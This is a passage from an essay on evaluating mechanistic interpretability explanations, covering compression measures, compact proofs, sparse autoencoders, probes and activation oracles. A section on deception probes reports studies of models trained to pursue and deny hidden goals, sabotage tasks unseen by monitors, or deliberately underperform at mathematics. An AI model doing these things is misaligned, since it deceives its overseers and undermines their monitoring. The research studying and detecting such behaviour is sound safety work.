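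No single virtue is enough to make an explanation good. Conspiracy theories connect odd facts better than the official story does, but according to Ayonrinde and Jaburi they fail mainly because they lack simplicity. The straightforward explanation is accurate and precise, but it also lacks simplicity, since it treats every input separately and compresses nothing.

### Charging for what an explanation leaves out

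Brevity alone would favour a one-word account that is wrong about everything, so a sensible measure also has to charge for errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, proposed such a measure in 2024 under the name surprise accounting. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula

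total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The total description length is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus −log₂ of the probability that the explanation assigns to the observed behaviour. Description-length probing similarly counts the bits needed for both the probe and the labels the probe fails to predict.

Suppose a network answers yes or no to each of 1,000 inputs, and a rule that takes 50 bits to state gets all but 10 of the answers right. Stating the number of exceptions takes another 10 bits, because it could be anything from 0 to 1,000. Saying which inputs are the exceptions takes another 78 bits, which is log₂ of the roughly 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 inputs out of 1,000.

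| Account | Bits to state it | Bits for what it leaves out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Table of all outputs | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Rule with 10 exceptions | 50 | 88 | 138 |
| Rule with 100 exceptions | 50 | 474 | 524 |

The table of outputs saves nothing, since it only moves the 1,000 bits from one column to the other. The rule saves 862 bits if it has 10 exceptions, but with more than about 360 it would take more bits than the table.

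The same arithmetic shows when a rule deserves an extra clause. If a 20-bit clause takes care of five of the 10 exceptions, it saves 35 bits and is worth including. If it takes care of only two, it saves 13 bits and is not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of "hard to vary" uses this trade-off. They call an explanation E hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data and k(E) measures its complexity. If both terms are in bits, this is ARC's total surprise with a minus sign in front. An explanation is then hard to vary when no small edit would lower its total surprise.

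ARC's own example is a logic circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs go to both halves of the circuit. Each half has seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final OR gate combines the results. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. ARC explains this in stages:

1. With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total is 256 bits.
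2. The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. It takes 1 bit to point this out, and the total falls to 107.25 bits.
3. The NOT gates in the two halves match in a regular pattern, which takes another 15 bits to state. This raises the estimated chance of TRUE only to 78%, and the total barely changes, at 107.17 bits.
4. Wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. This takes another 7 bits, and together with the earlier observations it implies that one half always outputs the opposite of the other. One of them must therefore be TRUE. Nothing is left to explain, and the total is 23 bits.

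The outputs could be reproduced with the even shorter description "always TRUE", but that only restates the fact that needs explaining. Surprise accounting does not reward this restatement, because it takes the circuit as given and measures how surprising the behaviour remains once someone has pointed out parts of the circuit's structure. The third stage also shows why an observation that saves almost nothing at first can be worth pursuing.

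In this case, ARC knows that no better explanation is likely, because it built the circuit by choosing one half at random and then negating it. For a trained network, ARC suggests comparing an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If they match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

Surprise accounting doesn't always count against lookup tables. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated birthdays, the list may be the shortest account of its answers. ARC considers a table good enough whenever nothing else has a lower total surprise.

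### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

A related test measures an explanation by how much computation it saves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a network to prove lower bounds on its accuracy, then counted the arithmetic operations each proof needed. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

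Running a network on all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but this brute-force proof requires no understanding of how the network works. Gross and colleagues then worked out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to each number as to the number one below it, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to.

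Even partial knowledge of how the network works shortens the proof. In the input (5, 9, 40, 12), the largest number is 40 and the last is 12. Gross and colleagues used the network's structure to show that it must get this input right if it gets right every sequence made of 40, 12 and copies of 5, and every sequence made of 40, 12 and copies of 9. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. They call it the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to, which lets them treat all sufficiently small numbers together.

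| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column estimates how many free numbers are still needed to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the structure that the proof assumes. Proofs that take less computation tend to leave fewer.

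The refinement in the last two rows shows how understanding a network can improve a proof about it. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on some quantity y. When y = 1 the terms are 0 and 10, and when y = 2 they are 10 and 0, so the sum is always 10. A proof that finds the minimum of each term separately gets 0 + 0 = 0, because it uses a different y for each term. If the second term is known to depend almost entirely on y, the proof can add that term's average for each y to the first term before taking the minimum, which raises the bound to about 10. In these networks, using this kind of knowledge doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

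Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a harsh form of ablation. Researchers who test circuits replace the unexplained components with averages or zeros, whereas a proof has to replace them with whatever values would do the most damage. The guarantee is valid whether or not the explanation is right, but a poor explanation weakens it. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees were stronger for networks that matched the simplified description more closely.

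The worst-case assumption can also put the guarantee far below the network's actual accuracy. The networks are equally accurate in every row of the table, so a guarantee of 70% reflects the limits of the explanation and the proof, not the network. Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors mostly don't build up, but there may be no short explanation of why not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly as a way to evaluate explanations, but note that nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

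For this reason, ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks. It compares the problem to the digits of π, where mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits to be 0 because they see no pattern favouring any digit, though nobody has proved it. ARC would accept similar reasoning in what it calls a heuristic explanation, which assumes that no further structure exists until someone points it out. For the networks that find the largest number, a heuristic explanation along the lines of the cubic proof estimated the accuracy much more closely than the proofs did. But a heuristic explanation can be wrong without any sign of the error if it misses some structure, such as a component that cancels the one it describes.

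### Rival explanations of group composition

The proof test has also helped with a disagreement about networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group called S₅. A network trained on S₅ receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to output x⋆y, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as carrying out both.

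Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices with its ReLU units, and converts the product back into a rearrangement. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task and arrived at an algorithm based on cosets, which are sets of rearrangements that share part of their effect, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

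Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure in the weights that both accounts had missed. As an illustration, place three objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each of the six ways to rearrange them then rotates the triangle, reflects it or leaves it alone. Each rearrangement can be written as a matrix, and the ones that take the first corner to the second form a coset. Matrices and cosets are therefore two ways of describing what happens to the corners. Wu and colleagues found sets of points like these corners in trained networks. For four objects the points form a tetrahedron, and for five they are evenly spaced in four dimensions.

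They also described how the network uses the points. It scores each candidate answer z approximately with sums of the form

score(z) = −Σ over b, b′ of [b·ρ(g)b′] × ReLU(a·b − a·b′), where g = x⁻¹⋆z⋆y⁻¹

Here x⁻¹ is the inverse of x, so g leaves every object in place only if z is the right answer. The points b and b′ range over the whole set, ρ(g) is the matrix for g, and a is a fixed direction. The height of each point b is a·b.

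Let the triangle's three corners have heights 1, 0 and −1. The number b·ρ(g)b′ is 1 if g moves b′ onto b, and −½ if it doesn't. The sum then gives g a score of 2, minus 1.5 for every unit by which it moves a corner upwards, because ReLU sets the terms for downward moves to 0. The right answer moves nothing and scores 2. Swapping two corners whose heights differ by 1 scores 0.5. Each of the other three candidates moves corners up by a total of 2 units and scores −1. The right answer always scores highest, because every other candidate moves at least one corner upwards.

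To test their account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The program first builds an idealised network from the account and calculates the margin between the right answer's score and the next highest score. Because the score depends only on g, this margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs in S₅. The program then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, to check that the differences are too small to change which answer scores highest.

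The proof ran three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on S₅. Wu and colleagues could not obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the new account describes those 45% of networks. The result does not show whether the other networks work differently or the bound was too loose for them.

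The proof test showed that both earlier accounts left out something needed to explain the network's accuracy, though either may have looked complete on its own. It didn't show that they were false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the mechanisms in the two accounts mutually inconsistent, which seems too strong if matrices and cosets are both partial descriptions of what the network does with one set of points.

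### Dictionaries of features

Sparse autoencoders apply the idea of compression to networks far too large for these proofs. For an activation vector h, the autoencoder computes feature activations f and then an approximation ĥ of the original vector:

f = ReLU(W·h + b)
ĥ = f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + fₙ·dₙ + c

Each feature has a direction dᵢ, and b and c are offsets. The number of features, n, is usually much larger than the number of activations in h. Training makes the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² small while keeping most of the fᵢ at zero for each input.

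A short list of active features looks much simpler than a long vector, but whether it compresses the vector depends on the reconstruction error. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, each stored in 8 bits, so each vector takes 8,000 bits. A dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 50 are active at a time. Naming an active feature takes 14 bits and recording its strength takes 8, so the whole list takes 1,100 bits. This seems to save 6,900 bits per vector, but the calculation leaves out the reconstruction error.

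If the reconstruction misses 10% of the variance in the activations, the errors are about a third as large as the original numbers (√0.1 ≈ 0.32), so recording each error to the original precision takes only about 1.7 bits less than before. The 1,000 errors then take 6,300 bits, and the total is 7,400, a saving of about 7% from using the features. The dictionary adds 131 million bits, but the savings would offset this after about 230,000 vectors, which a language model produces while processing a couple of novels.

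If errors of this size don't matter, the features give the shorter description. They take about 1,100 bits, while writing the original numbers to that coarser precision would take about 1,700. How much an autoencoder explains therefore depends on how precise the account needs to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same point by citing Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can only ever interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision. An account that leaves out the small errors may be enough for steering the model roughly but not for guaranteeing safety.

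The size of the dictionary also affects the length of the description. With about a million features, naming each one takes 20 bits instead of 14. If only 40 are active at a time, their list takes 1,120 bits, slightly more than the list of 50, so the larger dictionary gives a longer description even though fewer features are active. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that training autoencoders to minimise description length gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and made the autoencoders less likely to split one feature into many.

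A good compression of the activations may still not reflect how the network computes. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders find interpretable-looking features even in transformers with random weights. Such a network still processes real text, so its features may reflect regularities in the text that would survive almost any processing. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained network and restricted the autoencoder. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes, autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Those evaluations can therefore give high scores when the network has learned nothing, or when the autoencoder has learned very little about the network. To show that a set of features reflects the trained computation, a researcher needs a test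 that both the random network and the restricted autoencoder fail.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise another problem, which is that some features help to reconstruct the activations but have little effect on the model's output. An account that relies on these features is easy to vary, because someone could alter them without making its predictions about behaviour worse.

Transcoders come closer to describing a computation. A transcoder also consists of sparse features, but it takes the input of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output. Researchers can then replace the block with the transcoder and trace how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers. Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing used a method of this kind to build a replacement model for a network and graph the features behind the network's answer to a particular prompt.

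The graphs also contain error terms, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. With these terms, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is no evidence for the features, because the error terms would produce it with any dictionary, however poor. Two more informative tests are measuring how much of the output depends on the error terms and checking whether changing activations along a feature's direction in the original network has the effect the graph predicts.

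An ordinary sparse autoencoder re-encodes one layer's activations, so it does not explain how the network computed them. A transcoder is a stronger hypothesis, because it could fail to predict the block's output on new inputs. Even when it succeeds, it may compute that output by different steps from the network's. Parameter decomposition methods try to avoid this problem by splitting the trained weights themselves into components, and at least one does so by minimising a description length.

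### The choice of language

An explanation's length in bits depends on the language it is written in. The 50-bit rule for the 1,000 outputs would take one bit in a language that reserved its shortest symbol for that rule. *Evaluating Explanations* allows for this by defining length relative to a background theory.

A standard result limits how much the length of the shortest program can depend on the choice of language. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a translator of some fixed size, so the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most the size of a translator. If the data run to billions of bits, a translator of a few thousand bits hardly matters. For the 1,000 outputs, it would matter more than anything else. Explanations that people can read are usually short, so the choice of language can easily decide which of two is shorter.

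Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is already committed to the theory that the network's features are sparse and linear. Where that theory is wrong, this choice of language may make an explanation longer than necessary. Some recurrent networks, for example, store a symbol's position in the size of a vector. A dictionary of directions might need a separate entry for each position, whereas a language that could describe size would need only one rule.

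Compact proofs depend less on wording, because their length is measured in arithmetic operations, but they still depend on which property is being proved. For instance, a proof about accuracy need not explain which wrong answer the network gives.

### Short accounts that are false

The shorter explanation can be the wrong one. When Llama adds months, it adds two ordinary numbers and converts the sum into a month. Moving six steps round a circle of twelve is simpler to describe and also fits the model's correct answers, so a preference for brevity would favour the circle if those answers were the only evidence.

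A defender of the view can reply that an explanation must cover the swaps from month questions into addition problems as well as the answers. Over 60% of these swaps produced the predicted sum. Suppose the circle account is 100 bits shorter but can't predict these results, so it assigns equal probability to 100 possible outputs. Suppose the addition account assigns 60% to the predicted sum and divides the rest evenly among the other outputs. If the predicted sum appears 60% of the time, the circle account needs about 3 more bits on average to encode each result, so after 34 swaps it is no longer the shorter explanation.

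This reply works only if the accounts have to explain what happens inside the network as well as its outputs. Simplicity is then a reason to prefer one account to another when both explain the same interventions equally well, but it is a weak reason to believe a short account that nobody has tested with interventions.

Training also doesn't guarantee that a network uses the shortest method. If Othello-GPT relies on many narrow rules, a list of them will be far longer than the general rule about trapped lines, though the two will agree on nearly every legal move. The extra length is justified only if the list predicts something the general rule doesn't, such as which squares the network will misjudge after someone ablates the neurons for one of the narrow rules.

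## Do probes for behaviour add anything to the input and output text?

Suppose a chatbot's developers have trained it to deny that a certain protest took place. Someone asks about the protest, the chatbot answers falsely, and a probe on its activations predicts the false answer. The probe's target here is the model's own behaviour, so nothing outside the output specifies what the probe should detect. It could be reading any of four things:

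| What the probe may read | In this example | Evidence that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The topic of the input | The question is about the protest | Compare true and false answers on the same topic |
| The answer the model is preparing | The next word will be "No" | Reword the question so that the false answer begins with "Yes" |
| An intermediate state that causes the answer | A signal that the subject is forbidden | Change the signal and see whether answers on all forbidden subjects change |
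| A state that the answer conceals | The model could give the true account but asserts another | Compare the same denial from a model that has the true account and one that doesn't |

A probe that reads the topic or the next word would explain very little. The topic is already in the prompt, and the network's final readout predicts the next word perfectly without explaining it. The other two readings are more interesting, and both can be correct, since a concealed true account may also affect how the model words its denial. But the model might have given the same denial without the concealed account.

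When a model's weights are fixed, the text so far determines its activations, so anyone with a copy of the model can compute a probe's score from the text. In that sense, no probe can add anything to the text. A probe can only add something for a reader without a copy. That reader may be unable to work out the answer from the text, which is the kind of limit that usable information measures. Or the answer may depend on what this particular model learned in training, so even a perfect reader couldn't find it in the text.

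### A probe and a text baseline with the same accuracy

Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions, half of them about forbidden subjects. It gives false answers to 475 of the 500 questions about forbidden subjects and to 25 of the others. A simple text baseline that labels an answer false whenever the question is about a forbidden subject is right 95% of the time. A probe that reads the activations at the end of each answer is also right 95% of the time and makes the same 50 mistakes.

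Half of the answers are false, so there is initially 1 bit of uncertainty about whether each one is true. The baseline's verdict reduces this to 0.29 bits. The probe's verdict always matches the baseline's on these questions, so adding it doesn't reduce the uncertainty further.

A different probe with the same accuracy could add information. Suppose it is right about all 50 of the baseline's mistakes but makes 50 of its own, half of them on forbidden subjects. The two then agree on 900 answers, all correctly, and disagree on the other 100, where each is right half the time. Together they leave an average of only 0.1 bits of uncertainty per answer, so researchers need to compare the mistakes as well as the accuracies.

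A further test could still reveal a difference between the first probe and the baseline. Researchers could ask only about forbidden subjects, repeating each question until they had as many true answers to it as false ones. The baseline would label every answer false and be right half the time. The probe would do no better at its usual threshold of, say, 0.5. But it might score the false answers at about 0.9 and the true ones at about 0.7, and a threshold of 0.8 would then separate them. If it scored both the same, it would probably be detecting only the topic.

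Even a good result on this test would not prove that the probe had found a concealed state, because a reader who knew the history of the protest could also tell the answers apart.

### Describing activations in words

A probe can predict only the property its researcher trained it on. Some newer methods instead have a second language model describe activations in words. It can be hard to tell whether such a description comes from the activations or from the second model's own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They use "privileged information" to mean information that one can get by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting it.

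They tested two methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes needs no training. It replaces the x in a prompt such as "The official currency of x" with one activation vector from the target model, and the describing model continues the text. LIT trains the describing model on LatentQA, a set of questions and answers about activations, and gives it the vectors from every token position in a layer.

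The first tests used six sets of facts from earlier studies of these methods, such as which currency a country uses and which constellation a star belongs to. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same language model the input text and the question, without activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. With Llama, LIT beat the baseline on two sets of questions about athletes but did worse on questions about the origins of foods.

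LIT might have worked by recovering the input text from the activations and answering from that. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from Llama's layer 15 activations. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text and again averaged 64%. Results on these datasets therefore cannot show that a description contains anything beyond the input, though it still might.

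A better test needs facts that only the target model has learned. Li and colleagues invented a set of people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and trained the target on their biographies. They then gave the target a prompt containing only a person's name, and the describing model had to name the person's attributes. In the first version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names. The second shuffled them, and the third used invented attributes as well, such as a home country called Lumina. The table gives the results for the home country with Llama.

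| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's descriptions came almost entirely from what the describing model associated with the names. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, LIT named the country the target had learned 3% of the time and the country that fitted the stereotype 94% of the time. Its 72% is therefore not good evidence of privileged information.

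Li and colleagues then trained the describing model on facts about invented people too. It could now name the attributes of people who were not in its training data 15% to 33% of the time, roughly as well as a linear probe. But when the describing model had been trained on the people and the target had not, LIT still produced the "right" attributes 12% to 45% of the time, although a faithful description would have scored zero. A question could also mislead LIT. In one case the input was about a New Zealand coin, but the question suggested that the currency was the shekel, and LIT's answer matched the question.

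The zeros in the last row of the table may also be there because the target doesn't compute someone's favourite food when it reads only a name, even though it had learned most of the invented facts. No method can describe what isn't in the activations. This possibility doesn't explain the 94%, because a describing model that found nothing in the activations should not have confidently named a country.

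### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, responded to these criticisms by training on more varied tasks. An activation oracle is a language model, usually a copy of the target, that researchers train to answer any question about the target's activations. To insert a vector v, they add it to the vector h already at a placeholder position in the oracle, after rescaling it to the same length:

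h′ = h + ‖h‖·(v/‖v‖)

The training uses about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the test with shuffled facts. They trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, so it had never encountered the invented people. On open models, accuracy was about 5% without oracle training and 14% with it. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models' scores are low, but even the target model did not recall the facts reliably. It answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, yet did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

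They also tested models with secrets that were not in the prompt. Some of these models had learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's own knowledge can easily account for this, so it is good evidence that a description can contain privileged information, meaning information beyond what is in the input. But prompting methods, such as having the model complete a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is", also perform well, and the best of them beat the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret.

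Text reconstruction is still a problem for training and testing oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to split the target model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The questions had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the chance-adjusted score on the paper's benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435.

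On one task, the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An oracle of the original design averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it saw only the last token's activations and 2.10 when it saw the last 50. A language model that read the full text scored below 2.10. However, Bauer and colleagues found that extra training on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat a simple linear probe, and that in many settings one could learn the same thing by reading the model's written reasoning.

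Oracles also guess. For the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer in only 19.4% of cases. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a study in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that the activations can contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words.

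Researchers have changed both the questions they ask the oracle and how they train it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether the target believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeats the question with the options reversed in case the oracle is biased towards the last option. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that receives activations from every layer, and 37.5% of its training consists of questions about how the target represents its user.

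Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train their models without written answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one model learns to describe an activation and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description. AI agents that used these descriptions to investigate a deliberately misaligned model did better than the baselines. However, a paraphrase of the input might also help to rebuild an activation, so a text baseline is still needed even when the rebuilding is accurate. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims, and that editing them changed the model's output in specific examples. Those changes are evidence of a causal role, which reconstructing the input would not provide.

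### Truth and deception probes

Researchers trained early truth probes on statements that people had labelled true or false. The research post *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared about 1,500 linear probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, each trained on one of 18 datasets and tested on the others. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes reached over 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained directly on the test dataset. The best-generalising probe reached 92.8% of that accuracy on average.

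Such a probe may detect only that a statement sounds likely, since most true statements do. The post therefore tested the probes on common misconceptions, which sound likely but are false. By this test, 94.6% of the probes that transferred well measured more than likelihood, but many were still less accurate than prompting the model. Because people supplied the labels for many of the probes, even an accurate probe may have learned what people consider true rather than what the model considers true.

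In *Telling FIBS*, the largest recent study of deception probes, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to 152,980 conversations in which the last reply either did or did not contradict something established earlier. At the end of a test conversation, they usually added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and took the difference between the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". This cancels out anything that raises both scores equally, such as the topic.

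Hollinsworth and colleagues used two kinds of baseline. The first is a text monitor, which is another language model that reads the conversation and rates how suspicious it is. The second is self-report, which uses the probabilities the model itself gives to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it was truthful. The table gives results as AUROC, where 50% is chance.

| Test | Probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
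| Sabotage by agents, SHADE-Arena | 98.7% | 97.7% (best text monitor) |
| Sabotage by agents, BashArena | 98.0% | 97.6% (best text monitor) |
| Denials of a hidden goal, median of eight models | 90.8% | 91.3% (self-report) |

The practical difference is larger than the small gaps in the first two rows suggest. With thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. However, the agents had been instructed to carry out a hidden task, and the monitors did not see the system prompt or the agents' reasoning. Part of the probe's advantage may come from this missing text. This can't be the whole reason, because the self-report baseline had access to the same context as the agent and also caught fewer steps than the best probe.

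The hidden-goal experiments come closest to testing for a concealed state. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared copies of Qwen3.6-27B that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two copies denied having a goal that only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, nothing in the conversations indicated which denial was false, but the probe separated true denials from false ones with an AUROC of 99.5%.

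The two copies have different weights, so the probe might have merely recognised the copy. In other comparisons, a single copy was asked about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight copies. These comparisons vary the question and keep the weights fixed, so the two experiments together make it unlikely that the probe detects only the copy or only the topic.

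These results are good evidence that a probe can add something to the visible text. But the model's own output probabilities, which the text does not display, typically separated the denials about as well (last row of the table). In this case the probe adds information beyond the words the model produced, but little beyond the full output distribution. It may be detecting an inclination to answer "No, I wasn't truthful", which the model might have given as its answer.

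Other comparisons have had mixed results. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chan and others in which probes on a model's written reasoning did at least as well as text monitors at predicting whether its answer would be safe. They also cite a 2026 study by Sheshadri and others in which access to internal activations did not help an AI agent audit models, and one by Cooney and others in which probes were ineffective at detecting lies about hidden goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results in that setting, which they attribute to more varied training data and more flexible probe designs.

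### Deciding what counts as a lie

A deception probe needs labels for deception, and a false answer isn't enough, because the model may simply be mistaken. Hollinsworth and colleagues label a statement as a knowing falsehood if the model believes it to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

1. The conversation contains clear evidence for it, for example in the result of a search that the model has just run.
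2. The model states it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, and contradicts it only under pressure.
3. The model learned it in training, and could not have done well in training without it.

The first kind makes labelling easy, but a careful reader of the conversation can also detect the falsehood. The second relies on the model's behaviour in another conversation. In one test, the model first had to give the same answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten. The researchers then gave it a hint pointing to another answer, and if it switched, they counted the new answer as deceptive. But a hint can also change what the model believes, in which case the new answer is sincere.

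Politically sensitive questions raise a similar difficulty. Models developed in China sometimes answer them falsely, and the probes detected these answers with an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. But Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned the labels by judging whether the answers were true, so a text monitor with the right knowledge could also detect the false ones. The probe therefore helps only someone who lacks such a monitor. The labels also don't show that the model disbelieved its false answers.

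Labels based on a model's training can conflict with the probe's output. One of the eight copies had learned to underperform at mathematics and deny it, and the probe barely separated that copy's true and false denials (AUROC 63%). Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model probably didn't believe it had this goal in that context, partly because the AUROC rose to 93% when they put an example of the underperformance into the conversation. The rise is ambiguous because the example gives the model evidence about its own goal and also creates the kind of contradiction the probe had learned to detect. If researchers explained every miss by saying that the model lacked the belief, they could never show that the probe was wrong.

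Another copy of the model had learned to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computing power, but to behave like the original model with free-tier customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but flagged only 2% of the same denials when a free customer asked. This difference can be defended without relying on the probe's score, because the goal has little or no effect on how the model treats free customers.

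### Prediction and explanation

Someone who wants to stop a sabotaging agent can reasonably ignore most of these distinctions. A probe is useful if it flags sabotage earlier than a text monitor, makes different mistakes or takes much less compute to run. A probe that detects the topic rather than the behaviour can do all of this, as long as the two continue to occur together. But if the chatbot's developers trained it to tell the truth about the protest, such a probe would give a false alarm on every question about the protest.

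An explanation has to identify a state that also accounts for other behaviour. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a reason. Like Harding, he requires a representation to carry information and be used, and he also requires it to play a causal role in behaviour that continues under varied conditions. His example, from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, is a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by different routes. Each route would need a different description of the squirrel's muscles and nerves, whereas its representations of the feeder and the surroundings explain all the routes together.

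By this standard, the transfer of the deception probes is encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probes on contradictions of visible facts, and the probes also worked on sabotage, political falsehoods and hidden goals. All of these may involve a single state. But that state could be a side effect of lying rather than a cause of it. And, as in the True/False experiment with Gemma, directions that predict an answer well may not be the ones that change it most.

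Suppressing the state that the probe detects in the Bird Labs model could test whether that state represents the hidden goal. If it does, the model should recommend Bird Labs less often to business customers and change its answers when they ask about its goals. If only its reply to "Did you respond truthfully?" changes, the probe was probably detecting the answer to that question.

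## Does success under intervention show that the algorithm is the model's own?

The test suggested for the Bird Labs model would intervene on a direction that a probe had already fixed. Distributed alignment search instead adjusts its directions until interventions on them produce the output that an algorithm predicts. If the search has enough freedom, it might find such directions even for an algorithm that the network doesn't run.

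Philosophers have raised this problem about ordinary objects. On an early view of computation, for which Geiger and colleagues cite a 1967 paper by Hilary Putnam, an object runs a program if its physical states can be mapped to the program's states so that the two go through matching steps. In 1988, Putnam argued that almost any object meets this condition for almost any program. For example, a rock that lies on a table for seven minutes meets it for a program that alternates between two states for seven steps, ABABABA. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, since its temperature and surroundings keep changing, so "A" can stand for whatever states it is in during the odd-numbered minutes and "B" for its states during the even-numbered ones. Around 1990, John Searle similarly argued that so many molecules move in the wall behind him that some pattern of their movements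 must match the steps of WordStar, a word processor of the time.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that mappings like Putnam's describe only what the object happened to do, while a program also determines what would have happened from other starting points. Requiring a mapping to cover those other cases is not enough, because Chalmers showed that a rock with a clock and a dial attached would meet this requirement for every simple program that takes no input. He therefore also required the program's state to have several components, each matched to its own part of the object, and required those parts to influence one another as the program specifies. Searle's wall almost certainly fails this test, because there is no reason to expect that changing the molecules that supposedly stand for a typed letter would change the molecules that stand for the screen accordingly.

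Interchange interventions test Chalmers's conditions directly, since they change one part of a network and check the effect on the output. But Chalmers's reply assumes that everyone agrees on what the parts are. If researchers may first re-express the activations with an alignment map, they can choose the parts, and the problem Chalmers was answering returns.

### What counts as a part

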